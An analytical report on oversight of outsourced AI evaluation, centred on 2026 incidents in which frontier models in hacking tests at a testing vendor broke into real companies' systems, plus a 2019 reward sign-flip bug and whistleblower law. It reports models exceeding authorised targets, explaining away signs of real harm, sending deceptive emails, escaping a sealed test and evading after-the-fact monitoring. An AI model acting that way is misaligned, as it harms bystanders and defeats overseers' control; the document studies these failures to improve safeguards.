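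According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, both developers had sought significant control over publication, and Anthropic had become more open as negotiations went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. An evaluator with a good reputation has some bargaining power, because a developer that walks away loses the chance of its approval. That power would shrink if the developer could easily find a more accommodating evaluator.

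### Can six people review a frontier developer?

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal reports while also designing its own tests. In security audits of large organisations, he has seen two auditors find real faults in the areas they had time to reach and leave the rest unexamined. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomes the arrangement as the kind of transparency people have been asking for.

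Six full-time evaluators have roughly 10,000 working hours a year, which is enough to test a few important claims but far too little to read everything a large company writes. If they find that a monitor doesn't work, that finding is valid however little else they saw, but if they find nothing, the reader needs to know where they looked. Their presence may also affect work they never examine, because employees who know that an evaluator could open any file have a reason to keep their files in order. This works only if the evaluators choose which files to open.

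Outside evaluators could use AI agents to read more, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but they would face the same problem of omissions. At Anthropic, they would probably also be using the company's own models to look for faults in those models. Another developer's model might make different mistakes, but Anthropic would be unlikely to want to send it confidential files.

### What happened to the bank examiners

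Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is awkward because people who share an office with those they supervise may come to adopt their views.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to raise objections. One person he interviewed said this could begin within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on interviews at a single institution after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. He also found that supervisors were afraid to contradict their own superiors, a cause that had little to do with being stationed in a bank.

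*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) offers a more favourable view. Supervisors pay more attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank may receive more supervision than one of the same size elsewhere because the other banks in its district are smaller. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and did not grow more slowly or earn less. This suggests that close supervision can be effective, but the study measures how much attention a bank gets, not where the examiners work.

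Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. If an examiner is too lenient with a bank, a successor can still use those powers. An embedded evaluator's main power is to publish, so one who becomes reluctant to criticise has little else to offer. But bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, while METR's staff can publish their disagreements, which lets other experts judge whether the evaluators have become too lenient.

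A non-profit could ask colleagues who never visit the developer to challenge the on-site team's conclusions, but the team would need permission to share its evidence with them. In METR's 2025 review, Anthropic at first limited its confidential material to a small group and later let the group share information about the report with the rest of METR's core staff. The non-profit could also rotate its on-site evaluators, as bank regulators do, so that nobody stays long enough to become attached to the developer. But new evaluators need time to learn the developer's systems. Newcomers to the telephone system that Olson and Olson studied took about two years to learn it. If a frontier developer's systems are similarly hard to learn, an evaluator who leaves after one year will go before she can recognise many of the problems.

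## Who notices, and who answers, when outsourced work goes wrong?

In 2019 a programming mistake at OpenAI turned a training run upside down. Ziegler and colleagues were teaching a model to continue passages from books in a happy tone, using ratings from labellers whom Scale AI supplied. Training was supposed to raise

r − βd

where r is the reward model's score for a text, d is how far the text has drifted from ordinary language, and β sets how much drift counts. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, and the two errors together made training raise −r − βd. The model kept writing fluent English while moving towards whatever labellers rated worst. Their instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however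 innocent the opening.

The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. Labellers could see what the model was writing, but could object only by giving it a low rating. With each low rating, the reward model learned more precisely what people disliked. Because the sign of the reward was reversed, the language model was then trained to produce what they disliked, so more careful labelling would have made the problem worse.

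Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like Toyota's "Andon cord", which factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line. With such a mechanism, any labeller could have stopped the training without understanding the code or finding someone at OpenAI who was awake.

Requiring two labellers to pull the cord would reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 50 labellers has a 1% chance of pulling it by mistake on a given day. If one pull were enough, the run would stop needlessly on about 40% of days. If two were required, that would fall to about 9%, and a fault as obvious as OpenAI's would still stop the run quickly. But a cord works only for faults that labellers recognise. Labellers in the same study liked the copied summaries, so they would not have pulled the cord over them.

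### Tests that reached real companies

In some of the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, nobody was watching while the model worked. Irregular, a testing firm, builds simulated networks for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. Developers use these tests before release to learn how well a model can hack, so they run it without the safeguards that would normally block an attack. The simulated network therefore needs to be sealed off from the internet, but some of Irregular's were not.

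On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, which prompted Anthropic to check its own. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. It told Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

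Irregular ran the environment, which had an open internet connection. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Irregular had also given one invented company a name that matched a real website. When the model could not reach the invented company, it found the real website and attacked it instead. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither side tested every route to the internet before starting.

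The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, which would have given live monitoring plenty of time to work. But Anthropic generally used software to review only a sample of test records afterwards. If the sample had been one record in ten, the review would have had a 48% chance of missing all seven runs that Anthropic eventually found.

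The seventh run turned up in August. While collecting records for METR, which it had asked to investigate, Anthropic found a group of tests that its first search had missed, and one of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records from tests and training. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Preparing files for an outside investigator sometimes reveals gaps that an internal deadline had hidden, and here the preparation alone was enough to reveal one.

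Other developers had the same problem. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test at Irregular in which a model exploited a real website with the same name as the invented target. A Meta model also broke into another company, and Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that the model had changed that company's internal systems. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also broken into other companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it broke into three companies' systems in May.

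### Whose mistake was it?

| Company | First public account | How it described responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | A misunderstanding with its testing partner, which it would treat "as if the responsibility were ours alone" |
| OpenAI | By 5 August | A misconfigured environment and a misunderstanding with Irregular |
| Meta | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Irregular | August | Internet access that was available unintentionally |
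| Google | September | Inadvertent breaches during testing |

Meta was the most direct in blaming its supplier, attributing the open connection to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). But a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 7 August asked about Meta's own arrangements for containing its models, detecting unusual behaviour and approving tests with weaker safeguards. A U.S. House of Representatives letter to Anthropic said that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

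Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* leaves several things unclear. It argues that all the public cases came from "a single evaluation scenario" and were "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic described three different scenarios. The two companies may be using "scenario" differently, since one faulty setup could serve several invented stories. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment before publishing. But Google, which Irregular later said was among the developers it told in late July, said nothing publicly until weeks afterwards.

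Irregular also did not say how many incidents there were. According to The Record, the firm wrote of "several" and "a handful", and the computer scientist Alan Woodward complained of "a lot of marketing spin". Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that on 3 November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He also said the firm had solved the problem "during the same day where everything happened". Anthropic's incidents stretch back to January, so he presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault.

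Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation, because Lahav co-wrote RAND's guide to protecting model weights. Distance may not have mattered much either, since Irregular's investors had praised the company for working inside frontier developers. Experts can leave a connection open when each side believes the other has checked it.

#### The network or the model?

Whoever set up the unsealed network would bear most of the responsibility if it were the only cause. Anthropic at first leaned towards this view, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by Claude. It argued that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise.

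Anthropic later withdrew some of that defence. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5, which had uploaded a harmful package to a public software library, kept acting aggressively as the signs of a real internet connection became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

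These experiments support a fairer division of responsibility than either company's first statement did. Irregular could have prevented all four incidents by sealing the network, as Anthropic also believes. But Anthropic unintentionally trained the model to explain away evidence that it was harming strangers, and its own tests before release failed to reveal the problem.

The fourth incident resembles the case of the labellers in 2019. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, could not, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this run less thoroughly than the others, but giving a model a reliable way to end a test seems to take little effort.

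### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that a large security effort earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

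| What went wrong | What outside testers should now do |
|---|---|
| Nobody confirmed that the network was sealed | Check it before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision |
| The prompt made a false claim about internet access | Give an instruction not to use the internet |
| The prompt set no boundaries | List the permitted targets and actions |
| Some intended targets could not be reached | Confirm that the task can be solved |
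| Reviewers saw records only afterwards | Monitor the run live, end it if the model leaves its limits, and alert a person |

The change to the prompt is small but sensible. It replaces "You have no internet access" with "Do not access the internet", an instruction that still applies if someone leaves a cable in the wrong socket. The original statement would then be false, and a model that believed it might treat everything it reached as simulated.

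Anthropic also built a program that watches for attempts to escape a test and blocks them before they take effect. In its trials, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was a simulation.

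Anthropic has resumed outside testing under these rules, and says it follows them internally. They are stricter than the earlier ones, but Anthropic still has to find out whether a tester obeys them, and contracts often don't help with that. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security buyers, points out that these contracts define the targets and duration of one test but not the condition of the tester's equipment. If a tester discovers a bad setting three months later, its customer may have no way to learn which past tests used it. The commentary proposes recording the settings for every test, who approved them and what changed, as companies often do for their own software.

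### Was outsourcing the cause?

Cases that did not involve a commercial vendor help to answer this.

| Test | Who ran it | Access to the internet | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Irregular, for developers | Open by mistake | The seal, the monitoring and the models' judgement |
| UK test of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Allowed on purpose for Mythos 5 | The models went beyond what the testers had authorised |
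| Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked | Models found an unknown flaw and escaped |
| Anthropic's own recent tests | Anthropic | Usually blocked | Some settings were wrong, but no model damaged outside systems |

In early August, AISI reported that Mythos 5, while connected to the internet for a test, had created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to real software developers, according to The Record. OpenAI says AISI also found two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of which used a login token that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI's staff knew about the connection, so a misunderstanding with a supplier can't explain what happened. At OpenAI, the models broke out of a test that really was sealed, and no outside tester was involved.

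Anthropic has had trouble supervising its own work too. By spring 2026 it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of active environments for faults such as broken tasks or loopholes. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the monitoring software. Environments with loopholes may have contributed to the later incidents, because a model that learns to win by any available route may do the same in a hacking test.

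Outsourcing therefore explains why the connection was open better than it explains what the models did with it. A developer's own engineers can also leave a connection open, but when a second company is involved, each side may assume the other has closed it. Outsourcing also spread the mistake, because four competing developers had hired the same firm. Constantin observes that what looked like four companies each losing control of a model was largely a single problem at that supplier.

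Sharing a vendor could also have sped up the response, because when one customer finds a fault, the vendor can warn the rest. Irregular told the developers involved within days of hearing from Anthropic, if the published dates are right. The public had to wait for each developer's own announcement, and Google's came about seven weeks after Anthropic's.

A developer can also neglect contract work without any vendor making a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The 133 million unfiltered conversations average about 400,000 a day. Contractors would have had trouble noticing, since most had no reason to ask about such weapons, and any who did get an answer might have assumed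 that the project required it.

### A long way up

Reports of problems with labelled data pass through more people than reports of problems with a security test. A labeller who sees something alarming may have to tell a team leader, who tells the vendor's project manager, who tells the developer's purchasing staff, who tell someone responsible for safety. If each of them passes on 70% of justified warnings (an invented figure), only 0.7⁴, or 24%, reach the safety staff. A direct line would deliver 70% even if its operator were no more attentive than a team leader.

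Secrecy agreements like the one Katya signed at Mercor make problems harder to report. A worker who knows her customer only as "the client" cannot write to its safety staff, and she may not know which country's regulator to contact.

A contractor may not be able to tell whether anything is wrong. Suppose a chemist takes on a project writing detailed questions about poisons. The developer could be training a filter to refuse such questions or, through carelessness, training a model to answer them. The chemist would write the same questions in both cases. An employee could ask what the questions are for, and would probably worry if nobody could tell her, but contractors normally aren't told.

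Workers also have good reasons to keep quiet, as the sudden removals that Chris saw at Mercor suggest. If a contractor reports a safety problem, a manager can stop sending her work without giving a reason. Retaliation of this kind would be hard for her to prove and for her colleagues to detect.

A stop cord solves part of this problem. It works even if the labeller does not know the client's name, and it does not need four people to forward a message. But someone at the developer has to respond when a worker pulls it, and the vendor has to promise not to count the pull against the worker's speed.

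### Who may speak up?

The law protects people who report wrongdoing, but often only if they have the right kind of contract.

| Law | Does it cover contractors? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Protects only employees of a frontier developer whose job involves serious safety risks |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Yes, if they do not employ others | Covers suspected violations of law and substantial, specific public dangers |
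| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection bill | Yes | It is still a bill |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, including people who work for subcontractors and suppliers | The report must concern a breach of EU law |

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and subcontractors who worked on the most serious risks. SB 53 protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company and keep them updated on its response. A labeller at a vendor is excluded both because she does not work for the developer and because labelling is not risk management. The risk-management requirement also excludes many of the developer's own engineers.

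A contractor could argue that she was really an employee, as workers did in the claims that Scale settled. If a court agreed, California's general whistleblower law would protect her against retaliation by her employer. But that employer might well be the vendor, while the danger she reported was at the developer.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees who report AI-related violations of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety. It would also prevent companies from using contracts to waive these rights. Until Congress passes it, an American contractor's best federal protection is a narrow provision in a 2016 law on trade secrets. It shields people from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected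 violation of law. This can help a contractor who signed a secrecy agreement, but it does not restore work she loses for reporting.

European law gives contractors the most protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers self-employed people and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It overrides a secrecy agreement if the worker reasonably believes the disclosure is needed to reveal a breach. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. It is less clear how much the directive would help a contractor in Nairobi who works for a Californian vendor, because each EU country enforces it through its own law.

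A protected contractor still has to know what to report. Many unsafe practices break no law, and a contractor who trains a model for an unnamed client may not know whether the AI Act applies.

### Which duties stay with the developer?

The main AI safety laws put their duties on the company that develops the model, no matter who tests it. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows the same approach.

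Developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. They also agree not to retaliate against anyone who learns about serious risks through work for the developer and informs the authorities. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements to test its model and reduce serious risks, but it can show compliance in another way.

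These rules would have had a limited effect on the hacking tests. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but its definition is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The breaches at Irregular's customers seem to fall outside it. The EU code fits better because it sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the AI Act exempts much testing before a model reaches the market, and nobody has settled how that exemption applies when an unreleased model attacks a real company during a test.

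Reporting deadlines also start only when the developer knows what has happened. New York will allow 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If nobody reads the records for three months, the developer can still report on time. To change this, a regulator would have to require developers to look for incidents, for example by monitoring high-risk tests live.

None of these laws puts a similar duty on a testing firm. Irregular does not train frontier models, so SB 53 did not require it to report to the public, and RAISE will not either. Its contracts determine what it must tell its customers. A firm that discovers a fault affecting four developers can inform all of them and let each decide what to tell the public, which is roughly what Irregular did.

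The organisations whose systems the models entered would have to rely on older law. American computer crime statutes generally require intent, and no one has suggested that Irregular or its customers meant to attack strangers. A victim could sue for negligence instead. Courts usually don't hold a company liable for the carelessness of an independent contractor, but they make exceptions when the work is inherently dangerous or when the company itself chose or instructed the contractor carelessly. Running a skilled hacking model without its safeguards might count as inherently dangerous, and a prompt with no boundaries might count as careless instruction, though no court has decided either point.

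An organisation also has to know that it is a victim. Neither of the first two that Anthropic contacted had noticed an intruder until Anthropic, which owned the intruder, told them.
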